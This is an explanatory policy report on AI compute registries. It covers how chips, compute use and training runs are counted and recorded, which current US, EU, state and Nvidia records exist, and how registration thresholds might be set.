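# Registries of AI chips, compute use and training runs: who holds them, who may see them and how they are checked

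## What AI compute registries record and how compute is counted

An AI compute registry is a maintained set of records of who owns advanced AI chips, what work runs on them, and which large training runs developers declare. A training run is the long computation that turns data into a model. "Compute" means computing power, and it can refer to either a stock of machines or an amount of work done, a difference that matters for any threshold. Unlike a table of estimates, a registry has rules on who must report, who may read the entries and who may correct them.

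A government might want such records to learn who could train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. It might also want to check whether other governments are keeping an agreement, such as one that nobody trains a model above a certain size without safety tests. In both cases, the information is held by chip makers, cloud companies, developers and rival states, all of which have reasons to hide or distort it. A developer's training plans are commercial secrets, and a buyer who has evaded export controls will not report the purchase. The problem is harder between states. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, since one-sided restraint could put them at a strategic disadvantage.

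Outsiders can roughly estimate a company's compute without anyone's cooperation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, does this using financial filings, disclosures of power capacity and analysts' reports. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind had about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip, at the end of 2025. This estimate shows that DeepMind is among the largest users of compute in the world, but it is too imprecise to settle whether DeepMind had more than OpenAI and would be little use for enforcing a limit.

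### Chips, use and training runs

A chip record identifies one AI chip and gives its owner, location and status. An essay from about 2023 in the magazine Asterisk, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, describes a basic registry as a list of chip numbers and their owners, which the registry's keeper updates whenever a chip changes hands, breaks or is retired. With a complete list, a regulator could add up each owner's chips and see who has the capacity for a large training run.

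The owners and users of AI chips are often different companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that OpenAI rents most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and that Anthropic rents most of its compute from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A regulator with only chip records would therefore see large capacity at Microsoft and almost none at OpenAI, although OpenAI has the highest median estimate of use among the five developers that Epoch tracks.

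Compute-use records fill that gap. Each one shows how much of a cluster's capacity was in use, by whom and for what kind of work. (A cluster is a group of chips with fast links between them, so that they can work on one job.) These records would show a regulator that OpenAI is a very large user, but not that it had trained a very large model. Epoch AI attributes roughly half of OpenAI's 2025 compute to inference, which means running finished models for customers, and found in earlier work that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs. If a developer rents from several compute providers, each has only a partial record of its use, so someone has to combine them. An unregistered chip will usually have no use record either.

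A training-run declaration is a developer's statement that it plans to carry out, or has completed, a run of a given size. Asterisk calls a declaration made in advance "preregistration". The developer would describe what it intends to train and how, the safety measures in place, the previous generation's evaluation results and the tests that will follow. A regulator can learn from these declarations what the computing is for, but must rely on the developer to report every run and describe it accurately.

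Baker and colleagues' breakdown of verification shows how the records depend on one another. Inspectors must check that declared uses are what the declarant claims and that they follow the rules. They must also check that there are no undeclared uses, which requires an account of how known data centres used their capacity and some assurance that nobody has a hidden data centre. Training-run declarations supply the claims to check, compute-use records show how known data centres used their capacity, and chip records can help inspectors notice when chips have gone somewhere undeclared.

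Model registries are separate from registries of compute. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national database in which developers would register each qualifying frontier model before deploying it publicly. The entry would cover the model's size, architecture, training data, training compute, functions and evaluation results. Because registration is tied to public deployment, a model that a company trains and uses only in-house might never appear in the database, whereas a training-run declaration can reach the regulator before training starts. A regulator who has both registries can compare the training compute in a model's entry with the figure in the declaration.

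### Why chips can be counted

Chips can be tracked in a registry, whereas a registry of algorithms would be unworkable because anyone can easily copy an algorithm. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report led by three Cambridge institutes, OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, stresses that computing hardware is a physical good with finite throughput, so while one party uses a given piece of computing power, nobody else can. This also makes it possible to check whether the chip-hours recorded for a data centre's jobs match the chip-hours it had available.

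AI chips are easier to count because few companies make them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* covers world sales by following five vendors: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC of Taiwan fabricates around 90% of the most advanced logic chips that go into them, according to the notes to a draft AI treaty published by If Anyone Builds It, an advocacy site. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes, and two or three companies dominate the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. TSMC's share of the whole contract chipmaking market, which includes older kinds of chip, is lower, at 73% in the second quarter of 2026 according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share*. A registry that drew only on TSMC's records would miss the chips that Chinese foundries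 make for Huawei.

Because so few factories make these chips, registration could begin there. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that manufacturers and foundries report production volumes, technical specifications and sales to an international body. Each chip would then need an identifier that stays with it. Asterisk treats this as more or less solved, since manufacturers already give chips unique numbers that are relatively hard to remove, but the Cambridge-led report calls it an open question how to add a physical identifier cheaply without damaging the chip. The two views are probably closer than they look, because an ordinary serial number is enough for a seller who wants to keep honest records, while the open question concerns a mark that resists forgery.

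Large clusters of AI chips are hard to overlook. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* calculates that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and a cluster of that size also needs a building, a grid connection and permits. An owner could still put the data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Most large data centres hold general-purpose machines, so a satellite image of one does not establish that it contains AI chips.

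### Units for capacity and units for work

Computational work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each in effect a single addition or multiplication. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, and rules about training runs usually specify such a total, for example 10^25 FLOP.

Capacity is a matter of speed, and here a registry's designer has to deal with the fact that chips work faster on shorter numbers. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on numbers 16 bits long and roughly twice as many on numbers 8 bits long. US export rules get round this with total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies the speed in trillions of operations a second by the bit length:

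TPP of an H100 = 989 × 16 = 15,824

At 8 bits, the chip's speed doubles and the bit length halves, so its TPP hardly changes. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives about 15,800 for the same chip. A TPP of 4,800 or more is one of the tests US rules use to identify advanced chips, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). A data centre's TPP is the sum of the TPPs of its chips.

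Researchers more often use the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is still in use, although newer Nvidia chips have largely replaced the H100.

Both measures describe only peak arithmetic. They leave out memory and the speed of the links between chips, which help determine whether a thousand chips can train one model together or only do separate jobs. A chip record meant to show training capacity also needs fields for memory and link speed.

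The chip-hour, one chip available or in use for one hour, connects capacity with work. It is the natural unit for compute-use records, since cloud companies already know how much capacity each customer has taken. To get from chips to FLOP one also needs the utilisation, the share of its peak speed that a chip delivers in practice, which is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other:

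training compute in FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds × utilisation

### What 758 chips can do

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, set a threshold of 12 million TPP in a November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s. TechCrunch's figure, relayed in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), is about 750. The number depends heavily on the chip model. Reaching the threshold would take 2,500 chips that only just meet the 4,800 test, but only about 330 TPUv7s, so a registry that recorded quantities without chip models could not be used to apply the threshold.

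A single training run on these 758 H100s, at an assumed 40% utilisation, would perform about 3 × 10^17 useful operations a second and reach 10^25 FLOP after about 386 days, or 7 million chip-hours. It would take 515 days at 30% utilisation and 309 days at 50%.

| H100s in the cluster | Total TPP | Days to 10^25 FLOP | Days to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 758 | 12 million | 386 | 3,860 |
| 20,000 | 316 million | 15 | 146 |
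| 101,000 | 1.6 billion | 3 | 29 |

A company with access to 758 chips crosses the capacity threshold on its first day, even if it only ever uses them to answer customers' queries. Under a training threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the same company would have nothing to report for more than a year. It might never have to report, because few developers would spend that long training one model.

A developer that rents 20,000 H100s for fifteen days can complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP, which it must declare. But it owns no chips, and a regulator who checked capacity once a quarter could easily find those machines running something else. The developer might also spread the work over 27 sites, each just under 12 million TPP. Training across distant sites is inefficient, but a capacity rule applied to each site separately would miss the run, while a training rule would cover the total compute used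 across all sites.

Regulators choose how far apart to set the thresholds for training runs and for cluster capacity. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used both. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, companies had to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and clusters in one data centre with fast links that were capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. At 16 bits that speed takes about 101,000 H100s, the last row of the table, and such a cluster could complete a reportable run in about a month. The capacity rule therefore covered roughly the clusters that might soon be used for reportable runs. BIS set its threshold of 12 million TPP for a different purpose, and it is less than a hundredth of the order's capacity threshold.

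A run's FLOP total depends on whether repeated operations are counted. To save memory, chips often carry out some operations a second time instead of storing the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator who declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The declaration is not a lie, but the gap between it and the use record is a problem for compute accounting, which checks that declared uses add up to the capacity a cluster had. A registry's rules have to specify which number the developer should declare, or require both.

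### Declarants, custodians, verifiers and relying parties

Every registry needs four roles filled. The declarant is the company or state that must submit records. The custodian stores the registry and controls its operation. A verifier tests the entries against outside evidence, such as the serial numbers in a rack or the power a data centre draws. A relying party is anyone who acts on the contents, such as a regulator considering a fine, a cloud provider deciding whether to accept a customer, or another state deciding whether to keep holding back its own programme.

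One body can fill several roles. BIS is both custodian and relying party for the reports that chip exporters file with it, and it can also act as verifier. This causes no problem as long as BIS is the one that needs to trust the records. But if China were to limit its own training runs based on American entries, it would be relying on a registry held by its rival. It would then have good reason to want a neutral party, meaning a custodian or verifier that no reporting or relying party controls.

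Asterisk suggests that the developer and the data centre, which are usually separate companies, might both register the same training run. A verifier could then compare the two accounts, and a false declaration would pass this check only if both companies made it.

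## Who holds records of AI chips and training runs today

As of early December 2026, no government runs the double registration that Asterisk suggests. Different bodies have built a few partial records for different purposes. The US Commerce Department receives reports on some chip shipments, Nvidia holds location data on some of the chips it has sold, and the European Commission receives notices about the largest AI models. Much of the US record-keeping is only weeks old.

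### Customer records under the BIS remote-access rule

US export controls have for some years barred companies based in China from buying the most advanced AI chips, but those companies could still rent them abroad. As a result, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

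BIS reversed that position in November with an interim final rule, which takes effect while the public can still comment on it. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier of advanced chips needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives certain companies access to a "significant volume of computing power". The rule applies to access by companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A significant volume is more than 12 million TPP, or 758 H100s. Far fewer newer chips are needed to reach it. National Law Review puts the number at 334 of Nvidia's B200s, or four racks of 72 B300s.

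The threshold applies to the computing power that the restricted companies can use, whatever the size of the data centre. It also covers "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese developer therefore could not avoid the threshold by splitting a run among small sites that worked as one pool.

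A supplier that wants to show it did not know of a prohibited use must "obtain and be able to provide" information on the data centre's own know-your-customer checks. This includes whether restricted parties directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. The supplier keeps this information, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can ask for it. If a data centre buys from three suppliers, each may hold a separate file on its customer checks, and nobody is responsible for comparing the files.

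If a data centre refuses to answer, BIS will presume that its supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt before shipping. This presumption gives data centres a strong reason to answer, since they may otherwise get no chips, but it does much less to ensure that their answers are true.

The required checks cover more than the customer named on the contract. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also applies to a customer outside the restricted countries that trains models for a company inside them. Katten, a law firm, advises data centres to track how much computing power they allocate to each customer group across linked sites. A data centre that follows this advice will in effect have a record of compute use, although it will hold the record itself.

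The duties continue after the sale. If a data centre later starts renting more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, and the operator or owner needs a licence even if it had no part in the original export. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that suppliers must warn recipients of this when they ship without a licence. Data centres that were already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Their applications could give BIS its first list of foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, but the list would omit any that don't apply.

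BIS also announced an interpretation of an older control that data centres will find harder to apply. It now holds that suppliers have needed a licence since 2023 if a restricted company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, meaning that it used more than 50% of the total computing power. A data centre that rents all of its 600 H100s to one Chinese firm provides about 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new threshold, but the firm's share is above 50%. If another data centre rents the same firm 1,000 of its 10,000 H100s, the share is only 10%, but the 15.8 million TPP exceeds the new threshold. Operators therefore have to know both how much computing power a customer uses and what share of the total that is, and they may not have recorded either figure for past years.

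In one case, BIS receives a figure for rented computing power without a licence application. Data centres may serve restricted companies above the threshold if the chips run only "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products or posts for users. According to Katten, the supplier must then send BIS the customer's name, the aggregate TPP and an account of its checks. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that suppliers file this report online. The law is unsettled, because the rule's preamble suggests that operators serving such systems will need a licence after 90 days. Katten recommends checking before relying on the exemption.

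The rule leaves out a large part of the world's computing power. National Law Review concludes that it does not cover a Chinese company renting chips in a US data centre, because those chips have never been exported. The rule does cover foreign data centres that American companies run.

The rule may also not last in its present form. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of it. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have let it control access through cloud services, but Congress has not passed it. A court might remove the duty to collect the new KYC records, which would undermine any registry built around them. Nvidia has asked Congress to write the rule into law.

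### Shipment and foundry reports

The same rule creates more conventional records. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Holland & Knight also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, but BIS's summary of the rule does not mention one. In the five countries, no licence is needed if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and BIS gets a monthly report.

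Law firms' summaries of the rule differ on who has to file. Katten's says in one place that the exempt American recipients must file and in another that the exporter must. Morrison Foerster and WilmerHale both say the supplier must, which is more plausible because the supplier would otherwise need the licence. On that reading, the seller or reseller files a report about the American cloud company.

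Each report is due on the first business day of the following month. National Law Review lists the contents: the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the export classification, the product name and stock number, the TPP, the quantity and the date. These details would let BIS total the computing power each American company has received in Malaysia under the exemption. They would also show a resale within the country if it was honestly reported, because transfers there are subject to the same requirement.

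Suppliers of AI chips can report a model and a quantity without serial numbers. Suppose a supplier reports 8,000 B300s for an American company's site in Malaysia. An inspector who finds only 7,500 there knows that 500 are missing. But if customs officers elsewhere seize 500 B300s, they cannot tell from the report whether these are the same chips. BIS's *Part 743*, the chapter of the export regulations on special reports, requires serial numbers for certain high-performance computers and for thermal imaging cameras. An exporter may therefore have to identify each camera, although AI chips are worth far more.

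BIS also receives some records from the factories. Since 2025, chip foundries have had to report every quarter on data-centre chips they make for "authorised" designers, which are those that meet certain BIS conditions. As the regulations stood in March 2026, the foundry had to name the designer, attach a know-your-customer (KYC) form and list the products and quantities sold. It could leave out designers that were also on BIS's separate list of approved companies. Registration would be easiest at this narrow point in the supply chain, but the reports cover only some of the chips made there and do not identify who bought the finished product.

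BIS can compare both sets of reports with licence applications or open an investigation. No outside body is responsible for checking that the reports are complete. A supplier that ships chips to Germany or Japan does not have to file the monthly report.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia holds a different kind of record, which comes from chips already in operation. Its Fleet Intelligence service began in 2025 to let customers monitor the health of their own machines. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program, called an agent, that the operator installs on its servers. The agent reads automatic measurements from the machines, known as telemetry, and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The agent cannot change settings on the chips.

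On the two most recent generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the service also supports attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of its identity and configuration. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, sends telemetry without attestation, which would presumably make it easier for an operator to pass off one chip as another.

Nvidia says the service monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, the type of chip most used for AI. That is a small part of the total. Even if all 100,000 were B300s, their total processing performance (TPP) would equal that of about 340,000 H100s, roughly a third of Epoch AI's low estimate of Google DeepMind's computing power alone.

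Until now, customers have chosen whether to use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool. On 30 November 2026, days before congressional hearings on its compliance with export controls, Nvidia announced that it would require all "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, unlike the general cloud businesses of Amazon or Microsoft. Nvidia gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no enforcement procedure or penalty for neoclouds that do not comply.

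The requirement has only been announced so far, but some firms may adopt the tool voluntarily. International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that it would install the tool if that helped its customers get approval for chips. If a licensing office gave weight to such records in its decisions, it could get wide coverage without a law.

When BIS inspects, the operator can use the records to show which chips it has and where they are. Nvidia and the operator can therefore see the records, and BIS can see them during an audit. Nvidia also plans to keep sending staff to customers' sites after delivery. Both the records and the visits depend on Nvidia, which profits from the sales it is checking, and the records do not cover rival companies' chips.

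It is unclear how precisely the service can locate a chip. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best. That would usually be enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two data centres in the same city holds it. The location also would not show whether a company in China was renting the chip, which is why BIS also wants the customer records.

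### Tracking duties that are not yet law

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make location checks a legal duty rather than a vendor's policy. It was introduced in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The bill directs the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips. The mechanism must allow reliable checks of whether a chip has been diverted to a forbidden destination.

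Commerce would choose the "mechanism". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists options including facility inspections, company attestations and signals that a chip sends in reply to a "ping". Company attestations would be close to today's reports, in which BIS mostly has to take the declarant's word, while pings could give Commerce evidence from the chip itself.

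The bill as introduced in 2025 also allowed the Commerce Department to keep a record of exported chips, including each chip's location and current end user. That provision comes closer to a true chip registry than anything now in force. Anyone designing a registry may want to check first whether the final text includes it.

The industry has disputed whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm his account. Its decision three weeks later to require foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that the weaker options,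 at least, are infeasible.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) raises two objections to the March version of the bill. The first is that its on-site audits are "periodic", so an operator could prepare by moving chips in or out, whereas nuclear inspectors can come at short notice. The second is that Commerce has up to one year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the first objection is sound, because a count on a known date establishes only what was in the building on that date. The bill would also require chip makers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

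The bill now has a good chance of passing. Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 4 December 2026 that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed the day before to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The negotiators had made only minimal changes. The final text was not yet out, and neither chamber had voted on it. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the one-year deadline in the March version would give Commerce until the end of 2027. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, whose provisions on remote access might give BIS some of the authority it may now lack.

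Malaysia, one of the countries these American measures are aimed at, has required a permit since July 2025 for the export, transshipment or transit of US-made high-performance AI chips. It also plans a disclosure scheme for GPU imports and power use. Collecting both is sensible, because import figures give the number of chips that should be in the country, and power use can be compared with the number a data centre declares. For example, 20,000 H100s at full load would need more than 25 megawatts, so there would be reason to inspect a data centre that declares that many but draws only 10. Low power use would not prove smuggling, since the chips might be idle.

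### Declarations of training runs

A regulator could not learn from any of the records described so far that a developer is training a large model. Executive Order 14110 briefly required companies in the United States to report current and planned training runs, and to say who held the resulting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Owners of very large clusters had to report the clusters' location and total computing power. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly, but never finalized it, and the order's repeal four months later removed the rule's basis. The order's scheme was the only one in the US to put training-run declarations and records of computing capacity under one custodian.

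The main duty now in force to report large training runs is in the EU AI Act. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or the developer learning that it will. A developer normally knows the size of a run when it reserves the chips, so the notice should often come before training ends.

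A cluster of 101,000 H100s can nonetheless reach 10^25 FLOP in three days, well within the two weeks allowed for notification. A developer that decided on such a run at short notice could finish it and still notify the Commission on time. The duty therefore works well for learning which powerful models exist but is much less suited to stopping a run before it finishes.

The Commission's AI Office handles the notices, and the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk, subject to protection for trade secrets. The developer must also keep records of the computing power and time used for training, and give them to the AI Office on request. The Commission can demand further information, evaluate a model itself and fine the developer. However, it does not receive a matching report from the data centre, so it has no routine second record that would reveal, for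 example, that a run reported as 9 × 10^24 FLOP actually used 1.2 × 10^25.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses training compute only to decide which developers it covers, and does not require them to declare their training runs to anyone. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. All of them must report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

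New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers register as companies and do not file a separate declaration for each model they train. New York will therefore have a list of who is subject to the law, which is useful for enforcement but cannot support compute accounting.

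### An outside count, and what nobody neutral does

Epoch AI's public estimates are the only record in this section that doesn't depend on someone submitting a declaration, and anyone can read them. If a government published a total for the chips in its country, Epoch's figures would be a reasonable first check on it. The check could reveal an error of half a million chips but not 758 H100s in a rented hall. Epoch has no right to enter a building or demand a customer list.

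Governments, chip suppliers and Nvidia hold the other records. An ally of the United States may accept this arrangement, but China probably would not. Proposals for a neutral custodian exist, but no such body yet receives compulsory reports. The table's last row lists the work that remains undone as a result.

| Record | Who reports | What | To whom | Threshold | Who may read it | Who checks it |
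|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KYC records under the BIS rule | Foreign data centres | Customers' ownership and control | Chip suppliers | 12 million TPP for restricted companies, across linked sites | Supplier; BIS on request | Supplier, then BIS if it investigates |
| Monthly shipment reports | Chip suppliers | Parties, destination, model, TPP and quantity | BIS | Shipments to US-headquartered companies in five countries | BIS | BIS |
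| Quarterly foundry reports | Chip foundries | Designer, product, quantity and KYC form | BIS | Data-centre chips for authorised designers not on the approved list | BIS | BIS |
| Fleet Intelligence | Operators, through Nvidia's agent | Chip identity, location and condition | Nvidia | No size limit; to become compulsory for non-US neoclouds | Nvidia and the operator; BIS in audits | Nvidia, through attestation and site visits; BIS in audits |
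| Chip Security Act (not yet law) | Depends on the mechanism chosen | Location or inventory of exported chips | Commerce Department | Advanced chips sent abroad | Depends on the final text | Depends on the mechanism chosen |
| EU AI Act | Developers | Models that reach the threshold | European Commission | 10^25 FLOP | Commission; the public for the list of models | Commission |
| California SB 53 | Developers | Safety frameworks, risk summaries and incidents | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue for some duties | The public for frameworks; the state for the rest | State authorities |
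| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers | Company registration | Department of Financial Services | Large frontier developers | The state | State authorities |
| Epoch AI's estimates | Nobody | Chip stocks, sales and use | Epoch AI compiles them | None | Anyone | Epoch AI, from public evidence |
| **Work no neutral party does** | Collecting compulsory declarations | Combining chip, use and training records | Storing the records | Deciding who is above it | Controlling access | Inspecting sites and comparing accounts |

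## Deciding what must be registered and by whom

The records that governments and Nvidia keep today grew out of separate laws and policies, so nobody designed them to fit together. Someone designing a registry from scratch has to start with its scope, above all the size below which a cluster or training run doesn't have to be reported.

### Which chips, clusters and runs to cover

No sharp line separates AI chips from other processors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore bases registration on computing capacity. It would require registration of any set of chips usable for AI that exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, are connected by links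 that carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on the same jobs. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would therefore have to be registered.

A rule based on speed can miss older chips, because it takes so many of them to reach the limit. The draft treaty therefore adds a memory test of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. Seventeen of Nvidia's older 80-gigabyte A100s are only about as fast as five H100s but would still need registering. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes how a developer could add old, unregistered chips to registered ones and push a training run over a threshold without the regulator knowing.

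Reports differ somewhat on how low the threshold for registration should be. The Cambridge-led report on computing power advised regulators to leave out small-scale and non-AI computing and to revisit their thresholds regularly, according to the Bennett Institute for Public Policy's *Artificial intelligence* (2024). *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) favours a fairly low threshold for data-centre chips because a registry is cheap to run and makes it much easier to extend oversight later. The case for a low threshold seems stronger for chip records than for compute-use records. A custodian can quickly delete an unnecessary chip entry but might never find a chip that nobody recorded, while compute-use records are more work because somebody has to keep filing them.

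The threshold for clusters should follow from the threshold for training runs. If the registry is to include every cluster that could complete a declarable run within a given time, the threshold in chips is the run's total FLOP divided by the useful operations one chip performs in that time. At 40% utilisation, completing a run of 10^25 FLOP within a year takes about 800 H100s, and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 80.

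*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that four give numerical thresholds. These are Scher and colleagues' draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). The last column below is calculated from their thresholds, again assuming 40% utilisation.

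| Proposal | Runs needing a licence or monitoring | Banned runs | Clusters needing a licence or monitoring | Time for the largest exempt cluster to reach a licensed or monitored run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Above 16 H100s | 18 days |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | About 100 H100s | 7.9 years |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | About 1,000 H100s | 289 days |
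| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | None given | 10^25 FLOP | None given | – |

Under *Keep the Future Human*, the owner of just under 1,000 H100s would not need a licence for the cluster, but could use it to finish a training run that does need one in less than ten months. Scher and colleagues mainly aim to prevent runs of 10^24 FLOP, which would take 16 H100s about five years, so the 18 days in their row are less of a problem than they appear.

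A low threshold is hard to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still find most facilities of around 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, but that detection gets much harder below that size. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a shipping container. A registry therefore depends mainly on declarations and sales records for small sites. The draft treaty forbids owners to split a cluster among small sites that work together, but the custodian would be more likely to notice such a split if it added up chips by owner as well as by site.

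Thresholds for training runs leave out inference, so a company that only runs models for customers would appear only in compute-use records. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify, because the model produces answers much as it would for a customer and then learns from them. A registry's rules need to specify whether the FLOP used to produce those answers count as training.

Later fine-tuning can also take a model over a threshold. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers report a single total for initial training, retraining, fine-tuning and other later work. This is straightforward within one company but harder when a second company continues the training. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes its weights, and another company then spends 2 × 10^24 FLOP on improving it, the finished model has had 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training, but neither company has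 carried out a run of 10^25. A registry can identify such models if the second company has to name the model it started from and declare the cumulative total. Scher and colleagues instead set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training. They had existing models in mind, since by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP, and many had openly available weights.

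Any fixed threshold also becomes less useful over time. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months. At that rate, performance that took 10^25 FLOP to reach would take between 1.2 and 1.6 × 10^24 two years later. The custodian or regulator therefore needs the power to lower the threshold without a new law or treaty. McKernon and colleagues also suggest a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on data from dangerous fields such as biological weapons, compared with 10^26 for other models.

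### What to put in each record

McKernon and colleagues recommend asking only for information that serves a stated purpose. A practical test is whether anyone who relies on the registry would ever decide differently without a given field.

| Record | Minimal set: always needed | Fuller set: needed for some decisions | Fuller set: merely convenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Identifier, model, owner, site, status, date of last change | Owner's ultimate parent, site operator, past owners, links to other chips | Declared end use, price |
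| Compute use | Cluster, period, chip-hours available, chip-hours per customer, training or inference | Customer's ultimate parent, model or project, number of the matching run declaration | Expected applications and their risks |
| Training run | Developer, sites, dates, total FLOP and how the developer counted them, any earlier model it builds on | Chip-hours, number of parameters, amount of data, safety measures and test results | Detailed architecture, list of major customers |

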